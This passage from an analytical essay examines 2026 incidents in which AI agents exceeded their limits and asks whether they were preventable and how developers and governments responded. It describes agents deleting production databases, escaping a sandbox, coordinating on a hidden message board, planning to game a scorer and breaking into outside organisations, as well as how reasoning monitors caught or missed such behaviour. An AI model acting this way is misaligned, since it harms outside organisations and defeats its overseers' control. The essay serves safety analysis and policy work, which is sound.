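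The outage lasted 30 hours. Tom's Hardware reported that Railway then recovered the data, apparently all of it. Railway already delayed some deletions by 48 hours in case a customer had made a mistake, but the delay did not cover the command the agent used. The company has since extended the delay to more deletions.

PocketOS's accident was preventable even by the strict test, with Replit's accident, which was reported around the world, as the warning. Any of three precautions would have prevented the loss or made it trivial: a token with fewer permissions, a confirmation step or a backup stored with another company. But responsibility was divided, since Railway designed the tokens, Cursor supplied the agent and Crane decided where to keep his backups. Crane says he followed the vendors' advice to use the best available model and give it explicit safety rules.

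*An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reports that one of those rules prohibited destructive actions without permission. A written rule like this works only if the agent follows it. The Therac-25's manufacturer made a similar mistake by leaving out the hardware interlocks. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken. That list is weak evidence of why the incident happened, because a language model can write a plausible confession for almost any mistake.

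Neither deletion was a serious incident as defined here, because the owners got their data back and the agents did not break into anyone else's systems. It is hard to know how common such deletions are. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) is an AI-generated summary in a public database of AI incidents. It records "significant data loss", although Railway restored the data at about the same time. Security companies publish much larger counts, but they sell protection against agents and often define incidents loosely, so their figures are useful mainly for finding cases to investigate.

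### How OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI used a test called ExploitGym to measure the hacking skills of its model GPT-5.6 Sol and of a research model it did not plan to release. Each agent had to exploit a flaw in a piece of software. The agents ran in *sandboxes*, isolated computer environments meant to keep them off the internet. To see the models' full abilities, OpenAI ran them without the filters its products use to block dangerous requests. The agents could still fetch software packages from a server inside the company that they all shared.

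OpenAI later published a technical report with a detailed chronology. The agents had begun misusing the shared server in May, during training, while working on tasks unrelated to hacking.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people saw or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left a first message on the server, asking for a missing file | |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the server | Around this time, an OpenAI team noticed messages and forbidden internet access |
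| 26–27 June | Gained administrator control of the server | An alert led staff to the agents' activity; they advised that the test could continue |
| 4–5 July | Used the server so heavily that it failed | Staff discovered the takeover, shut the server down and began rebuilding it |
| 7 July | | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and started a new message board | |
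| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face announced the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| 19–20 July | Took over more of OpenAI's own systems | After a new alert, OpenAI stopped the test and traced the intrusion to its agents |
| 21 July | | OpenAI announced its part in the incident |

The agents got in by combining passwords left exposed online with previously unknown software flaws. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of its code.

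OpenAI invited three outside researchers to study the agents' behaviour, two from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Over 90% of the agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours joined in quickly. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of success but would give the others information.

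Most of these agents had tasks that were probably impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that some model had solved.

Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct answers without doing the tasks. They did not submit them, because they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had found each answer. OpenAI had set up no such check, so submitting the answers would have worked. OpenAI describes the agents as searching online for solutions, whereas Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. On either account, the agents broke in to help them get a passing score.

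The researchers spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, although they used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report, but they say they disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that, when drafting the report, they considered whether it might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. OpenAI's safeguards and its handling of the incident were outside the investigation's scope, so the evidence on whether the incident was preventable comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

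### Whether OpenAI could have prevented the attack

OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble three times before the attack: in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July.

Staff investigated the alert of 27 June and found that agents were using the server as a message board and as a route to other machines, but still advised that the test need not stop. This looks more like Vaughan's normalization of deviance than Perrow's argument that nobody can tell beforehand which of many warnings matters. Perrow's argument would fit better if dozens of similar alerts had come to nothing that month and staff had reasonably ignored one more. In their defence, staff would have expected some strange activity, because agents in a hacking test are supposed to behave like hackers.

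The evidence was much stronger on 5 July, when staff found that agents had taken control of one of OpenAI's own servers. The company responded with a narrow repair of the kind Barry Turner would have recognised. It blocked the methods the agents had used, reported the flaw to the server software's developer and resumed testing two days later. The agents were back on the internet within about a day. OpenAI could have kept the tests switched off until someone had read the agents' messages and understood what they were doing.

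He would also have recognised the reason, which was that the company's information was not all in one place. The staff who responded on 27 June knew about the message board, but OpenAI says that when the server failed a week later, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the board or what it meant.

OpenAI has since expanded a monitoring system that reads agents' written reasoning. OpenAI says the system, had it been running, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company was already using such monitoring on its internal coding agents, so the remedy was available. A day's warning would probably have been enough to stop the tests in time, because on 19 July staff began stopping them about five and a half hours after the first alert. But OpenAI's estimate of the warning time is probably optimistic, since it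 was made after the company learned what the agents had done. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and the one on 27 June had not stopped the test.

The Foundation for American Innovation calls the attack a normal accident, but it lacked the tight coupling that Perrow's theory requires. The problem developed over two months, and staff shut down the server on 5 July without much difficulty. Nobody could have listed the flaws that the agents would exploit the following week, but switching off the tests would have prevented the attack whatever those flaws were.

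The attack was preventable from 5 July, and arguably from 27 June. OpenAI's staff only had to treat the takeover of their own server as a reason to stop, which did not require imagining that hundreds of agents would organise an attack on another company. It would be harsh to blame them for failing to imagine that, because the attack surprised even one of the outside investigators, a specialist who called it "a major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence.

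### Break-ins that nobody had noticed

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The models were supposed to attack a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. They were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but the machines were online because Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests, had misunderstood each other.

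In one test, the invented target had the same name as a real company's web domain. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four separate runs and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In each run it eventually recognised that the system was real but carried on. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious code to a public library that Python programmers use. The code stayed up for about an hour, and 15 computers ran it, including one at a security company whose systems the model then entered. In the third case, a research model broke into a company's web application but stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

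In August, Anthropic found a fourth break-in while gathering records for an investigation by METR. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January 2026, six months before the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed the incident on 9 September.

The date of the first known serious incident therefore became earlier as companies searched. On 21 July, the earliest publicly known break-in by agents acting against their developer's wishes was from that same month. By 30 July the earliest was from April, and by 9 September it was from January. The date may change again, because the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything. These dates exclude the 2025 cases in which hackers deliberately used Claude to break into companies, because those were crimes rather than accidents. January 2026 is currently the right starting point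 for measuring a lag, but outsiders had nothing to respond to until July.

A simple check of the internet connection before the tests would have prevented all four break-ins, but it is less clear whether Anthropic had a warning. Nobody seems to have suspected the open connection before January, so the first break-in, though careless, is not proven preventable by the strict test. From then on, Anthropic had a record of an agent attacking a real target over the internet, but no one had read it. Reading such records was feasible, since Anthropic used automated tools to search about 481 million of them after finding the fourth case. The later break-ins were therefore preventable if an unread record counts as a warning, though that stretches the meaning of "warning".

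Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it described them as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in its models, which had apparently mistaken the real internet for part of the simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation, saying it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the original run and added clues that the internet was real. The model acknowledged that it might be doing harm but behaved much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

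In a simulated version of one of these situations, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time, which is still high. The research model that had stopped on its own usually continued the attack when Anthropic repeated the run, so it may have stopped only by chance.

Anthropic's tests are also a reason for caution about OpenAI's claim that monitoring would have caught its agents. One of Anthropic's new monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after a run, missed the Mythos 5 case because it relied on the model's reasoning that nothing was real. Another kind of monitor, which blocks actions while the agent is working, reliably caught such behaviour.

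### A British test with the internet switched on

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a British government body that tests advanced AI models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking test that the institute ran 122 times on seven models. In ten of those runs, between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

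In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused. On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic and stopped every run within an hour. AISI found no resulting harm, though it says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it. AISI described this near miss as coming close to harm, and that kind of description is the most likely to make people more careful.

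Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools, which was common practice. AISI had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and admits that it did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. Uneventful tests had probably made this access seem safer, as Willison feared would happen with coding agents.

AISI's test also shows how little time a warning may leave. OpenAI announced its agents' attack on 21 July, four days before the first of these actions. Anthropic stopped its own hacking tests on 23 July, the day it began its review and found signs of internet access, but AISI continued testing. OpenAI's announcement had shown that agents in a hacking test might attack real organisations, though AISI's staff may have thought that an escape from a sealed sandbox had little to do with a test that was open by design.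 Pausing for a week would have caused little disruption. The incident was preventable, though AISI had far less time to act than OpenAI.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in one of 35 runs, or 3%. The difference may be smaller than it looks because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions online, and later agents found and used them, so one bad run could have led to others.

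### Smaller incidents on real websites

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic disclosed a group of less serious cases, which *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts into four kinds. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to avoid limits on what it could fetch. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies.

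News coverage emphasised the government agencies, as in *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* (Moon, 2026). Anthropic called the impact minimal, but outsiders cannot easily check this because the company withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request. Anthropic took the cases seriously enough to cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

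The October cases came from Anthropic's everyday use of Claude as well as from its tests. They are arguably more informative about agents in normal use than the break-ins, which all happened in hacking tests with some safeguards switched off. However, the behaviour in the October cases was also much milder.

### What the incidents had in common

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, propose a framework for investigating such events. They divide causes into three kinds. System factors come from how developers trained and built the agent. Contextual factors come from its situation, such as the task, the tools it can use and any text it reads along the way. Cognitive errors are mistakes in the agent's reasoning, such as misunderstanding a request. Applied to these incidents, the framework gives roughly this:

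| Incident | System factors | Contextual factors | Cognitive errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Agent could delete data without approval | Test work and live data not kept apart | Disregarded an instruction to stop; wrongly reported the data as lost |
| PocketOS | Safety rules existed only as text | All-powerful token; backups deleted along with the data | Treated deletion as a routine repair |
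| Hugging Face | Training had rewarded some cheating; filters off | Impossible tasks; a shared server; messages from other agents | Expected a check that did not exist |
| Anthropic's four cases | Reckless tendencies that training had not removed; filters off | Open internet connection; instructions that denied it | Dismissed or misread signs that targets were real |
| AISI | Filters off | Open internet access; some tasks wrongly set up | Unclear whether the agent took its targets to be real |

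In most of these incidents, the agent could not finish its task in the intended way. PocketOS's agent had the wrong login details. Two of Anthropic's models could not reach their simulated targets, and the one in January broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task. Some of AISI's instructions wrongly implied that no legitimate solution existed. Blocked tasks cannot be the whole explanation, because some of AISI's agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed, but a blocked task is still a useful warning sign. Testers can check beforehand that a task is possible and give the agent a way to abandon it.

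The framework also shows why outsiders struggle to judge preventability. Ezell and colleagues want investigators to have access to activity logs, system documentation and details of the agent's tools. For Replit and PocketOS, the public had mainly the customers' accounts. In the other cases, the developer or tester held the logs and decided who could see them. Reading the same records more closely can also change the conclusion, as it did when Anthropic revised its explanation between July and September.

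The easiest fixes were nearly all changes to the agents' environment, such as restricting a token's permissions, keeping backups separate or closing a connection. These are old precautions, and they would have worked without any improvement in the agents' reasoning. In the attack on Hugging Face, however, OpenAI had isolated its agents and they found a way out. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. If they are right, prevention will depend more on people who see an early sign of trouble and have to decide whether to stop the run.

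## What developers and governments changed afterwards

OpenAI paused part of its model training after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and within three months of the company's announcement US agencies had published guidance on agents that exceed their limits. This response was faster than those for boilers or medical software. But safety practice is mature only when it is written down, enforced, independently checked and followed by a measured fall in harm. None of the new measures meets all four conditions yet, and some began before the attack.

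### OpenAI's pause and its 30-minute rule

Three days after OpenAI announced its part in the attack, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more details. OpenAI promised a technical report and published it on 26 August, along with a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

OpenAI's most disruptive measure was to pause reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, for the newest models it meant to release. Pausing this stage was sensible because OpenAI had found that agents probed its systems more and more often during one of the training runs behind the research model, and that the training had sometimes rewarded them for it. By late August some work was resuming, but the largest planned run was still on hold.

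OpenAI also now requires a monitor to read the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol when the model uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. Before the attack, OpenAI had monitored many training runs but not the hacking tests. Staff now have 30 minutes to show that a severe alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The new rule reverses the burden of proof. On 27 June, staff let the hacking test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have had to show that nothing was wrong, when in fact something was wrong. Kroll and colleagues recommend this kind of advance commitment.

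The rule might also have helped on 19 July. According to OpenAI's chronology, the first alert came at 12:03 and the first move to stop the tests came at 17:37. Between those times, agents read 956 passwords and other secrets and took control of a server outside their sandbox. A pause at 12:33 would have prevented both. However, OpenAI says the rule covers alerts from its reasoning monitors, and the alerts of 27 June and 19 July came from other security tools. The company is still deciding which security signals should trigger a similar response.

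Enforcement depends largely on the staff who receive the alerts. The "Changes made" section of the technical report includes several tools that OpenAI "is developing", such as one to halt tests across the company. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds to an alert. An internal safety group and a board committee reviewed the plans, but no outsider seems to have publicly confirmed that the monitoring runs everywhere OpenAI requires it.

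The best evidence of an effect comes from OpenAI's own tests. Agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they had the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in ChatGPT. OpenAI measured this by repeating one hacking test, not by counting real incidents. It also improved its monitor using what it had learned about the attack, so the monitor may do worse on unfamiliar misbehaviour.

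It is hard to say how much of this the attack caused. OpenAI attributes its stricter safeguards to both the attack and the abilities of its forthcoming Astra model. It might have tightened its security anyway before running a model that is better at hacking. Many of the training methods it is now applying more widely were in development well before the attack. OpenAI had also already told the Future of Life Institute (2025), which rates AI companies on safety, that it was improving its procedures for AI safety incidents. The attack probably led OpenAI to extend its monitoring to hacking tests and to pause training when it did, but most of the methods probably came from earlier work.

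### Anthropic and its outside reviewers

Anthropic's simplest change was to suspend live internet access in its internal evaluations, as Southern reported in October. Without that access, an agent cannot break into live websites, even if it ignores its instructions and no monitor notices. But the change covers only evaluations, and some of the incidents Anthropic disclosed that month happened during everyday use inside the company. Anthropic can also lift the suspension whenever it chooses.

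The cause of the change is clearer at Anthropic than at OpenAI. Anthropic searched its records because of OpenAI's announcement, found incidents of its own, and removed the connection that had allowed them.

In August, Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) from "very low" to "low". A security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), adds that the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its safety filters.

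METR, the non-profit that had helped investigate OpenAI's agents, reviewed this estimate. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but they attributed this mainly to the models not being capable enough to cause one, and less to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also suggested that its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence implied.

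This outside check was real and unflattering, but limited. The reviewers saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, though it removed nothing.

METR had much more access for its next assessment, of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that this time Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping competitors. A companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but said those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

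These outside reviews, some of them critical, began before the attack on Hugging Face. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) came out in October 2025 with an independent review by METR. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In May, METR (2026) concluded that an earlier Anthropic report had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk from automated research.

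METR has less influence than the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose assessments the utilities' insurer takes into account. A poor review from METR could embarrass a developer, but METR cannot force it to change anything.

### One engineer's rules for coding agents

Practice can also change after failures too small to make the news. *Cheap Code, Costly Judgment* (Davis, Amusuo and colleagues, 2026) describes how a co-author, a software engineering professor, spent 12 weeks directing coding agents as they built a system that makes teaching documents accessible to people with disabilities. He read almost none of the code. Instead, when agents kept making the same kind of mistake, he tried to add a permanent rule that would catch it or make it impossible.

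For example, he first asked other agents to check that the code respected the boundaries between parts of the system. As the code grew, these checks became expensive and inconsistent, so he catalogued the parts that ordinary software could check with the same result every time. Agents also wasted time breaking rules nobody had told them about. He built a tool that found the rules for the files an agent was about to edit and added them to the agent's instructions.

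By the end, the system had about 420,000 lines of code, supported by 1.16 million lines of tests, checks, documentation and tools. Written instructions alone had not been enough. The agents made 18,662 sets of changes, so breaking a given rule in only one of every 1,000 would have meant breaking it about 19 times. The agent that deleted PocketOS's data had also been given written safety rules.

These rules were written down and software enforced many of them, which meets two of the four conditions without any serious accident. But nobody outside the project checked the system's safety, and Davis and colleagues did not measure whether failures became rarer. The professor could also change anything he liked, while an engineer at a large company may see the same pattern of failures but have no authority to fix it.

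### Ten voluntary practices

On 16 October 2026 the US standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued guidance for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) uses the term "super intelligence" where most people would write "AI". Its ten practices cover preparing for an incident, detecting it, responding, recovering and reporting it. Many of them match mistakes that developers and their customers had recently made:

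| Recommendation | Where it would have mattered |
|---|---|
| Give an agent only the access its task requires | PocketOS, where a token allowed any operation |
| Stop agents communicating outside intended channels | OpenAI, where agents turned a shared server into a message board |
| Limit network access to an approved list where possible | Anthropic, whose test machines were online by mistake |
| Decide in advance how to grade severity | OpenAI, where staff let a test continue on 27 June |
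| Verify containment before restarting | OpenAI, which resumed testing two days after finding that agents had taken over a server |

The match between the guidance and these incidents is weaker evidence than it seems that the incidents prompted the guidance. Almost any competent list of security recommendations would have matched some of them. Limiting access is decades-old advice, and the guidance links most of its technical recommendations to an existing NIST framework.

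The US guidance defines a *control incident* as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise limits set by its operator, even if nobody outside is affected. By this definition, OpenAI had a control incident by 26 May, when its agents got around the block on internet access, more than six weeks before they broke into Hugging Face. A *near miss* usually means an event that almost caused harm, but the guidance uses the term for an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one. When an agent in the British institute's test tried to slip malicious code into a public project, the maintainer prevented the harm, but the US definition still counts this as a control incident because the agent had already exceeded its limits.

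The definition also leaves out the accident that Simon Willison predicted. If an attacker takes over an agent with hidden instructions, the agencies treat its actions as instructed, so a worm that spread this way would not primarily be a control incident. It would still be a cybersecurity incident, which other guidance covers. But anyone who later counted control incidents to judge whether agents had become safer could miss one of the main dangers.

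The written practices are not enforced. The NSA (2026) "strongly" encourages organisations to adopt them, and one practice suggests working with independent auditors, but developers can ignore both recommendations. A White House task force demanded disclosure from developers, and the Senate held a hearing in September, but neither created a legal duty to report.

### Reporting laws that missed the attack

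California already had a law, in effect since January 2026, that requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. But it counts a loss of control over a model only if someone dies or is injured. According to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, state officials said the attack on Hugging Face fell below this threshold.

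OpenAI did notify the European Union, whose AI Act of 2024 requires developers to report serious incidents. GovAI points out that the EU does not require an independent investigation or make developers share what they learn with competitors. The European Commission also could not fine developers of general-purpose models under the act until August 2026, a month after the attack. New York's law, signed in December 2025, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, but it is not due to take effect until January 2027.

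None of these laws was a response to the incidents of 2026. They also fit those incidents poorly, because legislators had mainly imagined released products hurting people, while most of the known break-ins happened during developers' own tests.

| Measure | Written | Enforced | Independently checked | Measured fall in harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's monitoring and pause rule | Yes | By OpenAI's own staff | Not publicly | Only in its own tests |
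| Anthropic's suspension of internet access | Yes | By Anthropic | Not publicly | None yet |
| Federal practices | Yes | No | Recommended | None yet |
| California's law | Yes | Yes, above a high threshold | No audit required | None yet |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Yes, with fines since August 2026 | No outside investigation of incidents required | None yet |

Neither California's law nor the AI Act prescribes how developers must contain agents during tests. The lag between the first known break-in by an agent and a binding rule on containment is therefore better treated as still open, at more than ten months so far. Counting California's law as the first binding rule would leave almost no lag, since it took effect in the same month as the break-in.

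### What was already under way

Work on the federal practices began before the attack on Hugging Face. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) summarises a meeting on 14 May, two months before the attack, that drew more than 400 people. The workshop grew out of the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025. That same month, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) called for emergency procedures in case people lost control of an AI system. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, issued its own brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*.

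The incidents seem to have changed officials' focus. The May workshop covered attacks on AI systems, misuse, malfunctions and unintended actions. The October guidance covers only agents that exceed their limits, and concentrates on training and testing, where the summer's break-ins occurred. Without those break-ins, the agencies would probably still have published something about AI incidents, but perhaps later and with less attention to testing. This pattern fits John Kingdon's theory of policy windows.

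The changes that the incidents most likely caused are therefore OpenAI's pause, its extension of monitoring to hacking tests, and Anthropic's suspension of internet access. One company can make any of these decisions alone and later reverse it.

### How nine other industries report incidents

Other industries have spent decades working out what people should report and to whom. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares US incident reporting systems for nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, medicines, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare.

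California's high threshold is normal by these standards, since mandatory systems usually cover only severe harm, such as deaths and serious injuries. But several of these industries also collect reports of near misses, which are far more common. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm.

Aviation has the best-known voluntary reporting system. Pilots and others send reports to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes their names, and with some exceptions the aviation regulator cannot use the reports to punish them. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. The railroad regulator copied it and had NASA run that programme too, but only 23 of about 800 railroads joined, and some later left because they thought it did not work.

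Wei and Heim doubt that AI would follow aviation's example. AI developers compete fiercely and guard technical details, and their industry has almost no unions, whereas unions help run some of aviation's other reporting programmes. But few companies build the most capable models, so a reporting programme with only a handful of members would cover most of them. Four of these companies had already agreed, through the Frontier Model Forum, to share information on threats, vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities, although the Future of Life Institute found it unclear how they used the agreement.

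Reports from developers would still miss much of what happens to customers. The public learned about the Replit and PocketOS incidents because users complained. Pesticide regulators faced a similar problem. The harm may appear on a farm, in a hospital or in a kitchen, so they gather reports from farm workers, doctors and poison control centres, among others.

Reporting rules can reduce harm, but their effect depends partly on how they define what must be reported. Wei and Heim cite research by Kesari on American laws that make companies report data breaches to state attorneys general. Complaints of identity theft fell by about 10% on average under these laws. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, so companies did not report thefts in which the thief had also taken the key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by about 13%. Complaints are only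 a proxy for harm, but this is better evidence of an effect than anyone yet has for AI agents.

Wei and Heim deliberately chose industries with well-developed reporting, which biases the comparison. Their cases show what a working system can look like, but can't be used to estimate how often industries succeed in building one. They also did not assess whether reporting is worth its cost for AI.

### GovAI's recommendations and the fear of lawsuits

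GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, wants lawmakers to:

- extend mandatory reporting to near misses
- include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use
- require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses
- require more reliable ways to attribute actions to particular agents
- specify which data developers must preserve
- test "safe harbours", legal protections that encourage early and candid reports
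- require developers to plan repairs, check that they make them and spread the lessons across the industry

These recommendations address real gaps. The research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face was never meant for release, so a law that covered only released products would not have applied to it. Hugging Face could not tell who had attacked it. Anthropic could correct its July explanation only because it still had the records.

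The main objection to honest reports is that they give evidence to anyone who wants to sue. A dated warning and an affordable remedy show that an accident was preventable, and they would also help a victim's lawyer show negligence. If OpenAI had expected a lawsuit, its lawyers might have advised it not to publish that staff saw the agents' activity on 27 June and let the test continue.

People in other industries hold back for this reason. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. A company may also keep fewer records, which would defeat GovAI's recommendation on preserving data.

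A safe harbour reduces this fear, but a broad one could leave victims without compensation. A narrower one would protect the report but not the conduct it describes, so victims could still sue using other evidence. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* also supports safe harbours. For a voluntary scheme, it suggests that developers pay a deposit and get it back in stages if they take part in good faith, which would give them a financial reason to report.

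GovAI's list also combines two aims that usually conflict, learning from incidents (through safe harbours) and holding companies accountable (through compulsory repairs). Wei and Heim found that few systems achieve both, because people who fear punishment stop volunteering information. Aviation divides the work between separate bodies: NASA collects voluntary reports, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents, and the regulator enforces the rules. GovAI's recommendations could work together if lawmakers divided the work in the same way for AI.

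The events of 2026 are mixed evidence on how much legal fear discourages disclosure. OpenAI published embarrassing details, but Hugging Face had already gone to the FBI, so OpenAI would have struggled to keep its role secret. Anthropic is a better example of disclosure despite legal risk, because it disclosed break-ins that some of the victims had not noticed. Nobody knows how many other developers have searched their records and kept quiet about what they found.

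## What would count against the pattern for AI agents

Safety practice for AI agents can no longer mature before the first serious incident, because the first known break-in, in January 2026, came before anyone had mature practice. It would still count against the pattern if practice matured before a *grave* incident, defined here as one that kills at least ten people or costs at least $1 billion. No publicly known case of agents exceeding their instructions has reached that level. The threshold is arbitrary, but people need to set one in advance. Otherwise a defender of the pattern could call any incident serious enough to explain a reform, and a critic could dismiss any incident as too small.

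### Four tests with dates

The four parts of the claim need the same treatment:

| Part | Measure | Result that would refute it | Check by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventability | Share of serious incidents in 2027 and 2028 for which an earlier document named the mechanism and an affordable remedy | Less than half | End of 2029 |
| Response | Binding, enforced rules in the US, EU or UK on how developers contain agents during tests | None | 21 July 2029 |
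| Causation | Containment and monitoring measures that developers introduced from July 2026 to the end of 2027 | At least half had an approved start date before 21 July 2026 and began no earlier than planned | End of 2028 |
| Effect | Control incidents per million agent runs on comparable tasks | Rate in 2029 no lower than the trend before July 2026 would predict | End of 2030 |

The preventability test should use only incidents for which investigators had complete records. Even then, a small sample could be misleading. If 60% of all such incidents were preventable, a sample of ten would contain four or fewer preventable ones about 17% of the time.

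Binding rules came within three years of the best-known accident for factory boilers, air traffic control, new drugs and nuclear operation, but not for steamboats, medical software or internet software. If none come within three years of OpenAI's announcement that its agents attacked Hugging Face, that would refute the idea that agent incidents bring quick reform, but reform might still come later. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that in October a White House task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for AI developers to report incidents to the government. If developers can still ignore that process in October 2027, that would be an early sign of a weak response.

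A safety practice's approved start date is better evidence than an early draft for judging whether an accident led to the practice. Developers want credit for foresight, so an auditor should check the dates.

The effect test compares the rate with an earlier trend because steamboats were already becoming much safer before Congress passed an effective law. Developers may be able to reconstruct the earlier trend for AI agents from old logs. Anthropic has already searched hundreds of millions of records for break-ins it had missed.

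### Four ways to fail

The best outcome that would count against the pattern is for safety practice to mature before a grave incident. Defenders of the pattern could reply that the smaller incidents of 2026 had taught the necessary lessons. They might be right, but their claim would then be much less bleak, because it would mean people can learn from accidents that hurt almost nobody.

Incidents could also recur without reform, as when PocketOS lost its database nine months after Replit's agent deleted another. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) provides a baseline for measuring this. It catalogues 487 publicly disclosed events from 2022 to 2026 and records the mechanism of each where the sources allowed. In 92 cases a system failed without any attacker, and 87 of those failures had real consequences. A researcher could list the mechanisms that had a known remedy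 by the end of 2026 and count how many failures in 2027 and 2028 repeat one of them. If most do, new rules and institutions have not changed practice enough to prevent these repeats.

A grave incident might be too large to recover from. Nobody can test this by waiting for one, so the evidence has to come from smaller incidents. One warning sign would be the worst incident each year growing much faster than the typical one, as happened with the cost of nuclear accidents.

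Finally, people might never attribute the harm to agents. Hugging Face did not know what had attacked it, and some of the organisations that Claude models broke into had noticed nothing. A technology looks safe if nobody recognises its accidents. Regulators could estimate how many incidents go unrecognised by having agents attack organisations that have agreed to it, without telling the security staff when. If the staff identified the intruder as an agent in only two of 20 attacks, the public record would probably be missing most incidents of that kind.

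### Why a count needs a measure of use

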